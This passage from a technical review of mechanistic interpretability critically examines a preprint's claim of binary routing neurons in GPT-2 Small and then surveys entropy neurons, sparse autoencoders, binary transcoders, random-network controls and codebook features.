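| 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 70.0 |

Balogh compares the seven neurons to a committee. While they agree, the layer changes its input little. When they stop firing, N2123 detects the loss of agreement and triggers the full nonlinear computation as a fallback.

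The table looks more like a gradual change than a switch, though. About 72% of tokens fall between the two extremes, and the output shrinks steadily from row to row. One continuous quantity in the layer's input could produce the same table if it pushed N2123 up and the seven down, and each neuron had its own cut-off. The number of the seven that were active would then indicate the level of that quantity.

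Balogh also tested whether a smooth function could explain the nonlinear part of the output, by fitting polynomials to it. The polynomials explained at most 6% of its variance in Layer 9 and 26% in Layer 11. But a sum of thousands of GELU curves can be smooth and still be hard to fit with a polynomial, so the poor fit is weak evidence for a discrete computation.

### How exclusive is "mutually exclusive"?

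Balogh reports that N2123 is 93% to 98% mutually exclusive with each of the seven default-on neurons, and calls the relationship "a hard IF/ELSE in the learned weights". Exclusivity here is the share of tokens with only one of the two neurons on, among tokens with at least one on. For example, N2123 and the default-on neuron N2 both fire on 18,259 of the 429,427 tokens where at least one fires, so they are 95.7% exclusive.

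That number is less impressive than it sounds. N2123 fires on 11.3% of all tokens and N2 on 78.3%. If they fired independently, both would be on for 8.8% of tokens and at least one for 80.8%, so exclusivity would already be 89%. Even if N2 were on every single time N2123 fired, which is the opposite of exclusion, the measure would still give about 86%. (These are calculations from the reported rates, not figures in the preprint.)

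By this report's own calculation from the same counts, N2 is on for about 32% of the tokens where N2123 fires and about 84% of those where it does not. The two neurons therefore fire together far less often than chance would predict. But they do not form an IF/ELSE, because the two branches of an IF/ELSE would never both run on the same token.

### Rules written as code

Balogh also turns bit patterns into rules, using a different group of eight neurons that shares only N2600 with the first. He chose the eight that best separate near-linear tokens from "barely nonlinear" ones (the 50th to 70th percentile of distance). He then wrote each token's states as eight bits, in the order N458, N2600, N2032, N2821, N1010, N3, N309, N1829. Some patterns are much more common among the barely nonlinear tokens.

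| Pattern | Neurons on | Times more common | Typical tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00010000 | N2821 | 41.1 | a, and, is, the, had |
| 00010001 | N2821, N1829 | 17.8 | was, and, the, to, his |
| 01010000 | N2600, N2821 | 13.9 | he, she, it, had |

Balogh writes the first row as a line of pseudocode that applies a function-word correction if N2821 is on and the other seven neurons are off. The second row becomes a correction for past-tense narrative, and the third a correction for subjects. An ELSE branch sends every other token to the linear default.

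The IF half of each rule describes something measured, but the THEN half is only a label, because the preprint does not test whether tokens with the same pattern receive the same correction. One could test this by replacing the layer's output with the average output for each pattern and checking whether the model's predictions stay about the same.

The labels are also uncertain. Balogh assigned them by looking at the tokens on which each neuron fires most, and acknowledges that nobody has checked them independently, for instance against software that tags parts of speech. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) gives another reason for caution. It replaced feed-forward layers of a larger model, GPT-2 Medium, with linear approximations and measured how much worse each prediction became. The need for the nonlinear layer depended on context. The initial impression that function words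 such as "the" needed it more than others "does not survive scrutiny". Thirteen features of a token, including its part of speech and frequency, explained between 0.2% and 1.3% of the variation. A list of tokens that needed the layer in one sample of Wikipedia had almost no predictive value for other Wikipedia articles (a correlation of 0.04) or for fiction (−0.06).

The preprint's evidence that bits are enough comes from the same eight neurons. A simple classifier predicted whether a token was among the most nonlinear 25%. It was right 79.2% of the time with the eight bits and 78.8% with the eight continuous activations, from which Balogh concludes that binarizing loses essentially nothing. However, always guessing "not among them" would be right 75% of the time (own arithmetic again, from the class sizes), so the bits and the continuous values both add only about four points. Their similar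 accuracy is weak evidence for Balogh's conclusion, because neither predicts the outcome well. The continuous values were clearly better at predicting the size of the layer's output, explaining 36% of the variance compared with 22% for the bits.

### Thresholds, random groups and an untrained network

Balogh ran three controls on the pattern of the seven neurons and N2123. The first repeated the analysis with five thresholds from 0.01 to 1. At all five thresholds, N2123 fired less often with each additional default-on neuron, so this decline does not depend on choosing a threshold of 0.1.

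The same control casts doubt on whether the neurons are nearly binary. A neuron that is always clearly on or clearly off would have the same firing rate at any threshold. The seven default-on neurons fire on average on 79.2% of tokens at a threshold of 0.01, 50.9% at 0.5 and 23.4% at 1. A typical "on" neuron therefore has an activation between 0.01 and 1 on more than half of all tokens.

For the second control, Balogh drew 1,000 random groups, each with seven neurons that fire often and one that fires rarely. N2123's firing rate changes by 94.3 percentage points between when none of its seven neurons fire and when all of them do, while the largest change in any random group was 53.5 points. Ten random groups scored better than the real one on the difference in output size, and 220 scored better on exclusivity, which fits the calculation above.

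The comparison with the random groups is somewhat unfair. Balogh picked the real neurons out of 3,072 because their firing tracks nonlinearity most strongly, but chose the random ones only to roughly match their firing rates. Eight neurons chosen for tracking the same quantity will naturally track one another. The control rules out firing rates as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out this selection effect.

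The third control was an untrained GPT-2 Small with random weights. In this model, N2123 fired on about 78% of tokens regardless of the other seven neurons, and the output size did not vary. So training produced the pattern in these neurons. But N2123 is an arbitrary neuron in an untrained network, so a stricter control would search the random network for its own best group of eight.

### Removing the layer and removing one neuron

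To test whether the pattern matters for the model's predictions, Balogh measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability a model gives to the correct next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

Balogh set the output of the Layer 11 feed-forward layer to zero for one group of tokens at a time, grouped by how many of the seven default-on neurons fired. Perplexity rose 43.3%, from 5.4 to 7.7, where none fired, and 10.1%, from 39.5 to 43.5, where all seven did. The percentage increase shrank steadily across the groups in between, so the number of these neurons that fire predicts how much the model relies on this layer.

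This result falls well short of establishing binary routing. Zeroing the layer also removes its linear part, so the test does not isolate the need for nonlinear processing. Replacing the layer with the linear approximation from *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, group by group, would isolate it. The intervention also does not manipulate the seven neurons that supposedly act as the switch. If they route tokens, turning them off where they are normally on should change the output in a predictable way, but the preprint does not report this experiment.

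The paper does report the equivalent experiment for N2123. Zeroing N2123 changes perplexity by less than 0.1%, whatever the other seven neurons are doing, and forcing it on while all seven are firing has no measurable effect. Balogh therefore calls N2123 "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it reflects the activity of the other seven but doesn't influence the model's output.

All 3,072 neurons in layer 11 compute their activations in parallel from the same input, and none receives another's output. N2123 therefore cannot respond to the other seven or trigger anything in its own layer. Layer 11 is also the last layer, so no later neurons could use N2123's output. Its firing and the inactivity of the other seven must have a common cause earlier in the network.

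N2123 is an indicator neuron, meaning that its activation predicts what the network is doing, but changing that activation does not affect the result. Changing the activation of a causal neuron alters the result in the way its supposed role predicts. Firing rates are not enough to distinguish the two, even when they differ as sharply as N2123's, which jumped from 0.5% to 94.7%.

### The same neuron and the model's confidence

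The distinction depends on which outcome is measured, and perplexity is only one possibility. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues had already studied this neuron, which they label 11.2123, in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024). It is one of six "entropy neurons" they analysed in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Balogh does not cite their work.

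An entropy neuron works through LayerNorm, a step that divides the residual stream by its standard deviation before the model scores each token. The neuron writes a large vector in directions that hardly affect any token's score. This raises the standard deviation, so LayerNorm shrinks everything else and the scores move closer together. If two tokens have scores of 4 and 2, the first gets 88% of the probability. Halving both scores lowers that to 73%, which raises the entropy of the prediction without changing which token ranks first. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes the same mechanism, along with neurons that lower entropy.

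Stolfo and colleagues tested the mechanism by ablating each neuron twice, once normally and once with the LayerNorm scale held fixed. Holding the scale fixed made a substantial difference for the six entropy neurons but none for 100 random ones. They also gave the model a passage twice in a row and, during the repeat, capped each neuron at its earlier average. Capping the strongest neuron, 11.2378, cut entropy by up to 70%. Capping N2123 raised entropy slightly, so this neuron made the model slightly more confident in that setting.

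A perplexity test can easily miss a neuron like this, because a change in confidence improves some predictions and worsens others. N2123 may therefore have a small causal role after all, by adjusting confidence rather than by routing tokens to a slow path.

Confidence may also explain an odd result in the preprint. Where all seven default-on neurons fire, the layer multiplies the correct token's probability by 0.85 on average, so Balogh calls its contribution noise and suggests skipping it. Yet skipping it raises perplexity by 10.1%. A layer that makes predictions less confident would produce this combination. For example, if the layer changes the correct token's probability from 0.9 to 0.7 in one place and from 0.001 to 0.01 in another, the average probability falls from about 0.45 to 0.36, but perplexity improves from 33 to 12 because it heavily penalises confident mistakes. There are also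 eleven times as many tokens with all seven neurons on as with none on, so the total increase in loss from removing the layer works out to about three times as large for them.

It is also unclear whether N2123 fires when a token is hard. Balogh suggests that it responds to words with several possible meanings. But perplexity is only 5.4 where none of the seven fire, compared with 32.3 overall, and N2123 nearly always fires in those cases. Stolfo and colleagues found that N2123 depends on induction heads, the attention components that recognise repeated text. The next token in repeated text is easy to guess, so N2123 may track how predictable the next token is, though nobody seems to have tested this.

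### Larger versions of GPT-2

The clean pattern did not recur in GPT-2 Medium or Large. In Layer 11 of Medium, N2123 fired on about 2% of tokens regardless of how many of the seven neurons fired, and the layer's output hardly varied. In the last layer of Large, the trend was mild and ran in the opposite direction. N2123 fired on 1.6% of tokens when none of the seven fired and on 10.1% when three did.

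This is a weak test, however, because Balogh looked at the same neuron numbers in all three models. The models were trained separately, so neuron 2123 in one has no connection to neuron 2123 in another, and Layer 11 of Medium is in the middle of the network instead of at the end. Balogh acknowledges the numbering problem and leaves a new search to future work. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible starting point, identifying the top three confidence neurons in Medium's last layer as 1083, 1108 and 3144. Replacing each one's activation with its average changed the loss in the original model but not in a version retrained to work without LayerNorm.

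Balogh's main alternative explanation for the results is limited capacity. GPT-2 Small has only 3,072 neurons per feed-forward layer, compared with 4,096 in Medium and 5,120 in Large, and may have to switch sharply because it has no room for smoother solutions. If so, binary routing would be a quirk of small models, and switching should be sharper in narrower networks and should sharpen in larger ones after pruning. Even within GPT-2 Small, Balogh reports the pattern of default-on neurons and an exception neuron in only six of the twelve layers, and finds nothing similar in Layers 4 to 6.

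### Binary masks in other language models

Other researchers use on/off states to map where a model represents a concept. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) points out that any such map depends on the researcher's choice of inputs and of a rule for turning activations into a statement about each neuron.

*CSP-Atlas* (Wilam, 2026) makes these choices unusually explicit. It studies a small transformer trained on Python code, with eight layers and 2,048 feed-forward outputs per layer, which Wilam calls neurons. Most of these outputs are exactly zero on any given input, so an on/off reading is more natural than in GPT-2. To find the neurons for a concept such as the for loop, Wilam wrote 50 programs for each of many combinations, such as a for loop with a list or a for loop with a dictionary. A neuron gets a 1 for a combination if the absolute value of its activation exceeds a threshold in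 a large enough share of the 50 programs. The concept's mask keeps only the neurons with a 1 in every combination.

These neurons might respond to the word "for" rather than to the loop. So Wilam built a second mask from programs that contain the word only in places such as comments and strings, and subtracted it from the first. If the first mask contains neurons 3, 17, 40 and 52 and the second contains 17, 52 and 90, then 3 and 40 remain. They are half of the first mask, so the concept fraction is 50%.

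At the lowest threshold and strictest consistency setting, the average fraction was 8.3% for language constructs, such as loops and imports, and 2.4% for built-in functions and types, such as print. Constructs scored higher at all nine combinations of settings, but the size of the effect varied much more with the settings. For six simple constructs in one layer, the fraction was 30.4% at the lowest threshold and 62.5% at the highest. The higher figure represents 10 of only 16 mask entries across all six constructs.

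Wilam argues that random masks would have almost nothing in common after so many intersections. But a neuron that fires on nearly any Python code would remain after every intersection, and an untrained network might have such neurons too. Wilam reports no ablations and no comparison with an untrained network, and says some of the neurons may have no effect on the model's processing. *What, Where, and How* (2026) applies the same kind of mask to several models and adds Rust.

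On/off masks may also discard the part of an activation that distinguishes one concept from another. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (*Neurons Speak in Ranges*, 2025) recorded entries of the hidden state in GPT-2, Llama and two other models as they processed texts on different topics. The entries that respond most strongly to one topic often respond to others too, but at different typical strengths. A threshold would mark such an entry as on for all of them. Suppressing only the range typical of one topic did up to 25 percentage points less damage to the others than masking the entire entry. Balogh studied neurons rather than these entries, so the finding does not directly contradict his preprint.

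Silencing a set of neurons can have visible effects even when silencing a single neuron does not. *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (2026) maps sets of neurons in thirty models for topics, languages and recurring patterns it calls archetypes, and tests the sets in one model, Qwen3.8-27B. In the published examples, which are selected successes, silencing an archetype's set removes the pattern from the model's answer but leaves the topic, while silencing the same number of random neurons changes neither. On most of the texts tested, silencing the set removed the pattern and silencing random neurons did not, but the topic survived less often. The paper does not quantify how often or how strongly the effect occurs, or describe how the maps were made.

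## On/off features found by sparse autoencoders and codebooks

A neuron's on/off state can miss a feature that lies along another direction in activation space. Sparse autoencoders are trained to find such directions. Each direction they find is present in only a few tokens, which resembles an on/off code, though its strength can vary. Because the autoencoder is also a trained network, some of what it finds may reflect its own training or the text rather than the model under study.

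### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a network with one hidden layer that learns to reproduce another network's activations. To train one on a language model, a researcher runs a large amount of text through the model and saves the activations at one layer. Each input to the autoencoder is a list x of these activations. The hidden layer has many more units than x has numbers, but only a few of these units can be active at once. Researchers call the hidden units latents. They often call them features too, but doing so assumes that each unit matches a property the model represents.

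In a common design called TopK, the reconstruction x̂ is

x̂ = D · TopK(E · x + b) + c

The encoder weights E and offsets b give each latent a score. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder D holds one direction per latent. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the active latents' directions, each multiplied by its score, plus an offset c that is the same for every input. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to reduce the squared distance between x and x̂, and leaves the language model unchanged.

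Suppose a layer has three neurons, the autoencoder has four latents, and k is 2. To keep the arithmetic short, let the offsets be zero and the encoder use the same directions as the decoder. The activations x = (1, 2, 1.5) then give the following scores.

| Latent | Direction | Score | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | (1, 0, 0) | 1.0 | 0 |
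| 4 | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | −0.4 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1.5 × (0, 0, 1) = (1.32, 1.76, 1.5), with a squared error of 0.16. If activations like this one were common, training would turn the first direction towards (1, 2, 0) to reduce the error.

Real autoencoders are far larger. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses some with 73,728 latents, trained on the 2,304-number activations of Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google. In the paper's main comparison, about 160 latents were active per token. Other designs replace TopK with a penalty on the total activation, a learned threshold for each latent (JumpReLU), or a selection of the highest scores across a batch of tokens (BatchTopK). The usual measure of success is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing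 the average activation.

### Labels written and scored by a language model

There are too many latents to label by hand, often tens of thousands, so another language model usually labels them. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) used a typical procedure. For each latent, Llama 3.1 was shown 40 passages that activated it, sampled from every tenth of its range of strengths, and described what they had in common. Llama 3.1 then had to use that description to distinguish 50 passages that activated the latent from 50 random ones that did not. The model judges whole passages in a test called detection, and in another called fuzzing it judges whether a highlighted token activates the latent.

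The result is an F1 score, which equals 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms). If a judge using a label correctly picks 40 of the 50 active passages and mistakenly picks 10 of the others, the score is 80 / (80 + 10 + 10) = 0.8.

An older method, simulation, has a language model predict how strongly a latent responds to each token, then correlates the predictions with the true values. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* that language models handle long lists of numbers poorly, so they ask only yes-or-no questions about whether a label fits the tokens on which a latent stands out.

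Quirke and colleagues examined a latent labelled as responding to the verb "search" and its variants. The label had perfect scores on both tests, yet the latent stayed off for several occurrences of those words. The scores did not reflect these failures because the inactive passages used for testing were random, and random passages rarely mention searching. The score therefore measures how well a label separates a latent's passages from unrelated text, which is easier than predicting when the latent will fire.

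### Presence and strength

An ordinary latent varies in strength when it is on, and its meaning can change with that strength. Quirke and colleagues describe a latent in SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, that fires inside the documentation of Python code when its activation is in the top 70% of its range. In the bottom 30%, it also fires in various texts unrelated to code. Treating the latent as simply on or off would mix the two uses, and a researcher who wanted to separate them would have to choose a threshold. Haider and colleagues found that the meaning of individual entries of the hidden state can similarly depend on their strength.

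The same problem affects reconstruction, because an autoencoder can store information in the exact strength of each latent, which a label such as "Python documentation" does not capture. If the strengths carry much of the information, a list of which labelled latents are on describes the layer incompletely, even if every label is right.

### Forcing every latent to be 0 or 1

Quirke and colleagues removed the strengths by replacing every positive score with 1 after TopK. A step from 0 to 1 has no useful slope for training, so they used the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead. Most of their experiments used transcoders, which have the same structure as autoencoders but predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. They also added a separate linear path to the transcoder, so that its latents would account for the part of the layer that a linear formula misses.

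A binary latent adds the same vector every time it fires. In the three-neuron example, let latent 1 always add (1.2, 1.6, 0) and latent 2 always add (0, 0, 1.5). For x = (1, 2, 1.5), the squared error is 0.20, slightly more than with graded latents. If the first component is half as strong, so that x = (0.5, 1, 1.5), the error is 0.85, compared with 0.04 for graded latents.

On SmolLM2-135M, the binary latents' fuzzing scores equalled or exceeded those of the continuous ones at every layer and every value of k when each latent counted equally. The binary transcoder had worse reconstruction, and substituting it for the original layer did more damage to the model's predictions. The advantage in scores vanished when Quirke and colleagues weighted each latent by how often it fired. At one layer, the most frequent binary latent fired on more than half of all tokens, whereas no continuous latent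 fired on more than 10%. These very frequent latents tended to have low scores, and a few of them can dominate a weighted average. If 99 latents each fire on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.9, and one fires on 50% and scores 0.4, the plain average is about 0.90 and the weighted one about 0.48.

Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information once held in weak activations moved into these frequent latents. If so, they argue, it may be impossible to remove polysemanticity from neural activations, because suppressing it in one place makes it reappear in another. They say they cannot prove this.

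A less sweeping explanation is that binary latents convey little information unless they fire often. One that fires on 0.1% of tokens conveys about 0.011 bits per token on average, while one that fires on half of them conveys a full bit. Training an autoencoder without activation strengths therefore strongly favors frequent latents, even if every feature in the network is clean but graded. The experiment shows that strengths carried information the reconstruction needed, but it is weaker evidence that the features themselves are irreducibly mixed. Quirke and colleagues suggest combining binary and continuous latents in future designs, which would suit either explanation.

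In their results for the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, the binary transcoder remained ahead after weighting, with a fuzzing score of 0.801 compared with 0.658. The loss of this advantage may therefore be specific to the smaller model, although a single training run is weak evidence. On SmolLM2-135M, binary latents also did better at three of four layers in a sparse probing test, in which a probe may use only a few latents to predict a concept. But the accompanying text describes the binary version as behind until further fine-tuning.

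Quirke and colleagues sorted the latents of one binary transcoder by fuzzing score, which measures how well a label fits a latent. They divided the latents into bins that fired about equally often in total, then set one bin at a time to zero. Nearly every bin had the same effect on the model's loss, but two bins with very high scores had larger effects. Below those very high scores, how well a label fitted a latent did not indicate how much the model's predictions depended on it.

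### More on/off features in later layers

Frequent latents are a known problem in ordinary autoencoders too. Quirke and colleagues note that a team at Google DeepMind tried to discourage them with an extra training penalty and did not find the approach especially promising. Cho and colleagues built a binary autoencoder around a penalty of this kind. It has no TopK step, and a latent is 1 whenever its score is at least zero. Training penalises the entropy of the latents over a batch of 512 activation lists. The entropy is low when each latent is almost always in the same state, so the penalty is largest for latents that fire half the time. A second penalty discourages pairs of latents from switching together.

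They trained these autoencoders, each with 8,192 latents, on several layers of Llama 3.2-1B and counted the latents that were active on enough tokens to be labeled. The binary autoencoder had about twice as many such latents in layer 14 as in layer 5.

| Layer | Binary | TopK | ReLU | Gated ReLU | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,012 | 3,531 | 1,922 | 17 | 335 |
| 9 | 4,675 | 3,179 | 1,914 | 100 | 417 |
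| 11 | 5,464 | 3,417 | 2,065 | 1,226 | 1,794 |
| 14 | 6,120 | 2,702 | 2,528 | 2,948 | 3,401 |

Cho and colleagues suggest that later layers contain more continuous features, each of which a binary autoencoder has to split into several on/off ones. For example, temperature could take three latents, which turn on above 10, 20 and 30 degrees. All three are binary, but together they describe one graded quantity, so needing more binary latents doesn't necessarily mean that a layer is more discrete.

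In one experiment that fits this idea, they grouped the bits in fours and let each group act as one graded latent. The number of active latents in layer 11 fell from 5,464 to 2,841, even though the number of available latents stayed the same. Reconstruction error also fell, from 0.0110 to 0.0066.

The comparison across layers is less convincing. Cho and colleagues say that the counts for ordinary autoencoders stay constant with depth, but the gated ReLU autoencoder and the transcoder show even steeper increases. Because both are continuous, splitting graded features into bits cannot explain their increases. The binary latents also became harder to label as their number grew, with the average score falling from 0.42 in layer 5 to 0.32 in layer 14.

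Binary latents have no strength to rank them by. To label them, Cho and colleagues used a graded measure instead of a plain count of when each latent was on. They ranked latents by how far their current state was from their average state, so a latent that is usually off ranks high when it switches on, and one that is usually on ranks high when it switches off.

They also compared prompts with eight solved examples of a movie-review task to prompts with none, and kept the 256 latents whose averages differed most. Adding the combined direction of these latents to layer 11 improved the model's answers to prompts without examples, and improved them more than directions built from other autoencoders did. The latents can therefore steer the model as a group, but the result does not show what any single latent contributes, or that the model needs it to be binary.

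### Similar scores from random transformers

A control with an untrained network can show whether an autoencoder's scores depend on anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with several random versions. In one, they replaced every weight with random noise of the same mean and variance as the trained weights. In another, they did the same but kept the trained token embeddings. A third used Pythia's weights from before training.

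As a further control, they gave the trained model a fresh random embedding each time a token occurred. They then trained TopK autoencoders on all versions, sampled 100 latents from each, and had a larger Llama model label and score them. In the largest Pythia model, the fuzzing results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the control with fresh embeddings stayed near chance. Reconstruction scores were often similar too.

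The control suggests why, since a random network still processes the same token in a consistent way. The word "small" always enters with the same embedding, random layers transform it in much the same way each time, and an autoencoder can find the resulting direction. In a randomised Pythia model that kept its embeddings, Heap and colleagues found a latent in layer 12 whose strongest activations were all on "small". This latent is easy to label and the label scores well, but the latent reflects the vocabulary rather than anything the network learned to compute. Probes have the same weakness when they succeed by recognising words, which is why Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks.

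Another measurement did separate the trained models from the random ones. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation spread over different tokens. A latent that responds only to "small" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models, this entropy rose in later layers, while in random models it tended to stay lower and did not rise in the same way. High entropy alone does not show that a latent is meaningful, since latents in the scrambled control also had high entropy but their labels were poor. However, some latents in the trained model responded to many different tokens and still had accurate labels, as one would expect of abstract features.

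Heap and colleagues therefore conclude that average label scores are insufficient evidence, but they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained models. They also point to exceptions, such as the smallest Pythia models, where random versions scored lower than trained ones. Bricken and colleagues (2023) found a clear difference between trained and random one-layer transformers, and Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. Chess may be a better test because a useful concept such as a knight fork doesn't correspond to one token, so an autoencoder can't find it just by recognising the input.

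### Autoencoders with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model unchanged and randomised the autoencoder. They began with artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, added about 20 of them together to make each sample, and trained autoencoders with the correct number of latents and sparsity.

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct its input well even when most of its dictionary is wrong. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none. BatchTopK, for instance, found 3 of the 3,200, counting a feature as found if a latent's direction had a cosine above 0.8 with it. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK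 recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones.

Real activations come with no answer key, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with three handicapped versions:

- a frozen decoder, in which every latent's direction is random and stays fixed while the encoder trains;
- a soft-frozen decoder, in which the directions can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points;
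- a frozen encoder, in which random weights determine what each latent responds to, and only the thresholds and the decoder train.

They scored all of them on explained variance, label accuracy, sparse probing with one latent, and causal editing. The editing test takes a fact such as "Paris is in France", replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo", and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The editing score is the average of success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts unchanged.

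If the best handicapped version is chosen separately for each measure, the scores look close to those of a fully trained autoencoder: 0.79 against 0.85 on explained variance, 0.87 against 0.90 on labels, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these measures don't establish that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. However, in the full results for BatchTopK in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, no single handicapped version comes close on every measure.

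| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, fully trained autoencoders did significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. It is therefore too strong to say that the baselines "match" trained autoencoders. Still, many of the gaps are small, which is troubling given how much of each baseline is random.

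An edit that does nothing should score about 0.5, because it fails completely at changing the target fact and succeeds completely at leaving the others alone. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is therefore only slightly better than making no edit. In the other Gemma layer and in Llama, every version, including the fully trained one, scores between 0.48 and 0.53. The versions are nearly tied there because none of them edits much.

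The soft-frozen decoder, which matches the trained version on editing and nearly matches it on labels, is also less random than it sounds. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A latent that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its random start can therefore still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any other direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. (The paper does not include this calculation.) Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature's direction is extremely unlikely to have a cosine of 0.8 or more with any latent's random starting direction, but partial alignment may be enough to edit a fact. They also tried tighter limits. At 0.95, which still allows a cosine of about 0.3 with another direction, the editing score was 0.681 and the probing score was 0.637.

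Label scores depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. Both decoder baselines have a trained encoder, so their readable labels don't show that random firing patterns are readable. The baseline with a frozen random encoder does test this, and only about 30% of its latents had label scores above 0.7. That is more than one might expect from random weights, but the trained autoencoder did much better, with an average score of 0.90.

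### Different seeds, and what defenders can reply

The features a sparse autoencoder finds seem to depend on the random weights it starts with, although a network's own features should not. Korznikov and colleagues cite *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) as evidence that autoencoders are highly sensitive to their initial weights.

Autoencoders trained from different seeds can learn different latents because many dictionaries can reconstruct the same data. For example, the activation vector (1, 1) can be the sum of latents along (1, 0) and (0, 1), or a single latent along the diagonal. Korznikov and colleagues also observed that after 5% of training, one JumpReLU autoencoder already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, while most of its directions were still close to where they had started. Autoencoders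 that start with different directions would therefore probably end with different ones. This is hard to see from the usual scores, which can stay nearly the same from seed to seed even if the latents change.

One defence of sparse autoencoders is that their latents represent information collectively, so two dictionaries might divide the same information differently. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by letting a probe use the five best latents for a concept. Fully trained autoencoders led the best frozen baseline by 3.0% to 7.9%. In their discussion, they treat this lead as too small to support the collective view, but in a caption they interpret it as a sign that learned latents combine better. Under either interpretation, the defence weakens the case for labelling, steering and ablating latents one at a time, as researchers do, because this practice requires individual latents to mean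 something.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, not a rejection of the method. They propose comparing every new design with the frozen baselines, so that a large lead would count as real evidence. They did not test transcoders, so their numbers do not apply to the binary transcoders of Quirke and colleagues. A claim about a particular latent can also be supported by better evidence than an average score, such as an intervention that changes the model's answer in the way the label predicts.

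### Codebooks built into the network

An older approach builds the discrete features into the network, which avoids the question of whether they belong to it. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) inserted a list of learned vectors, called codes, at each layer of a transformer. The layer finds the k codes closest in direction to the activations and passes on the sum of those codes instead of the activations. With k = 1 and the four directions of the earlier example as codes, (1, 2, 1.5) would become code 1 and (0.5, 1, 1.5) would become code 2, and all other information about the activations would be lost.

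Tamkin and colleagues then fine-tuned the whole network to do its original task through this narrow bottleneck. Choosing one code from 10,000 conveys at most 13.3 bits, while 128 activations stored at four bits each take up 512 bits.

Tamkin and colleagues ran their clearest test on an artificial language with a known structure. It has 100 states, each written as two digits, and each state can lead to 10 others with equal probability. They trained a four-layer transformer to continue sequences in this language. After fine-tuning with k = 1, they found codes in its feed-forward layers that switched on for a particular state, with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons. Other codes represented a particular digit after a particular state. There are 686 such combinations and only 128 neurons in a layer's output, so the codes had separated features that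 the neurons must have represented in superposition.

Tamkin and colleagues replaced the code for the current state with the code for another in all the feed-forward layers that carried state codes. The network's predictions moved almost entirely to the continuations of the new state. Changing one layer alone had a much smaller effect, so the network stored the state in several layers. Balogh's rules for GPT-2 lack this kind of evidence, which shows both that the code indicates which tokens the network will predict next and that swapping the code changes those predictions to match.

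The method also worked to some extent on ordinary text. In a 24-layer model with 410 million parameters, Tamkin and colleagues found codes that were active in passages on one topic. When they switched on the football codes by replacing one code in each affected codebook, the share of generated texts that mentioned football rose from 7.5% to 47.5%. Replacing all eight raised it to 95%. In a small model trained on children's stories, switching on the fire codes raised mentions of fire from 2.5% to 100%. Other codes had less obvious triggers, such as one that seemed to track fighting but responded to the word "the" and not to "quarrel" next to it.

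If codebooks cover both the attention and feed-forward parts of every layer, everything a layer adds to the residual stream passes through codes. Later layers cannot use anything the codes leave out, so the codes are causal by construction. Their labels could still be wrong, which is why the swaps were necessary. The two language models above had codebooks only on the attention heads, and their feed-forward layers remained continuous, so the guarantee that the codes are causal applies only partly to them.

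The altered networks also perform worse. In the artificial language, the original network followed a permitted transition 96.8% of the time, compared with only 63.7% for the one whose codes Tamkin and colleagues interpreted. Allowing 128 codes at once raised this to 95.8% but made the description much less simple. The 410-million-parameter model predicted the next token correctly 50.5% of the time without codebooks and 46.7% with them, about the same as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters.

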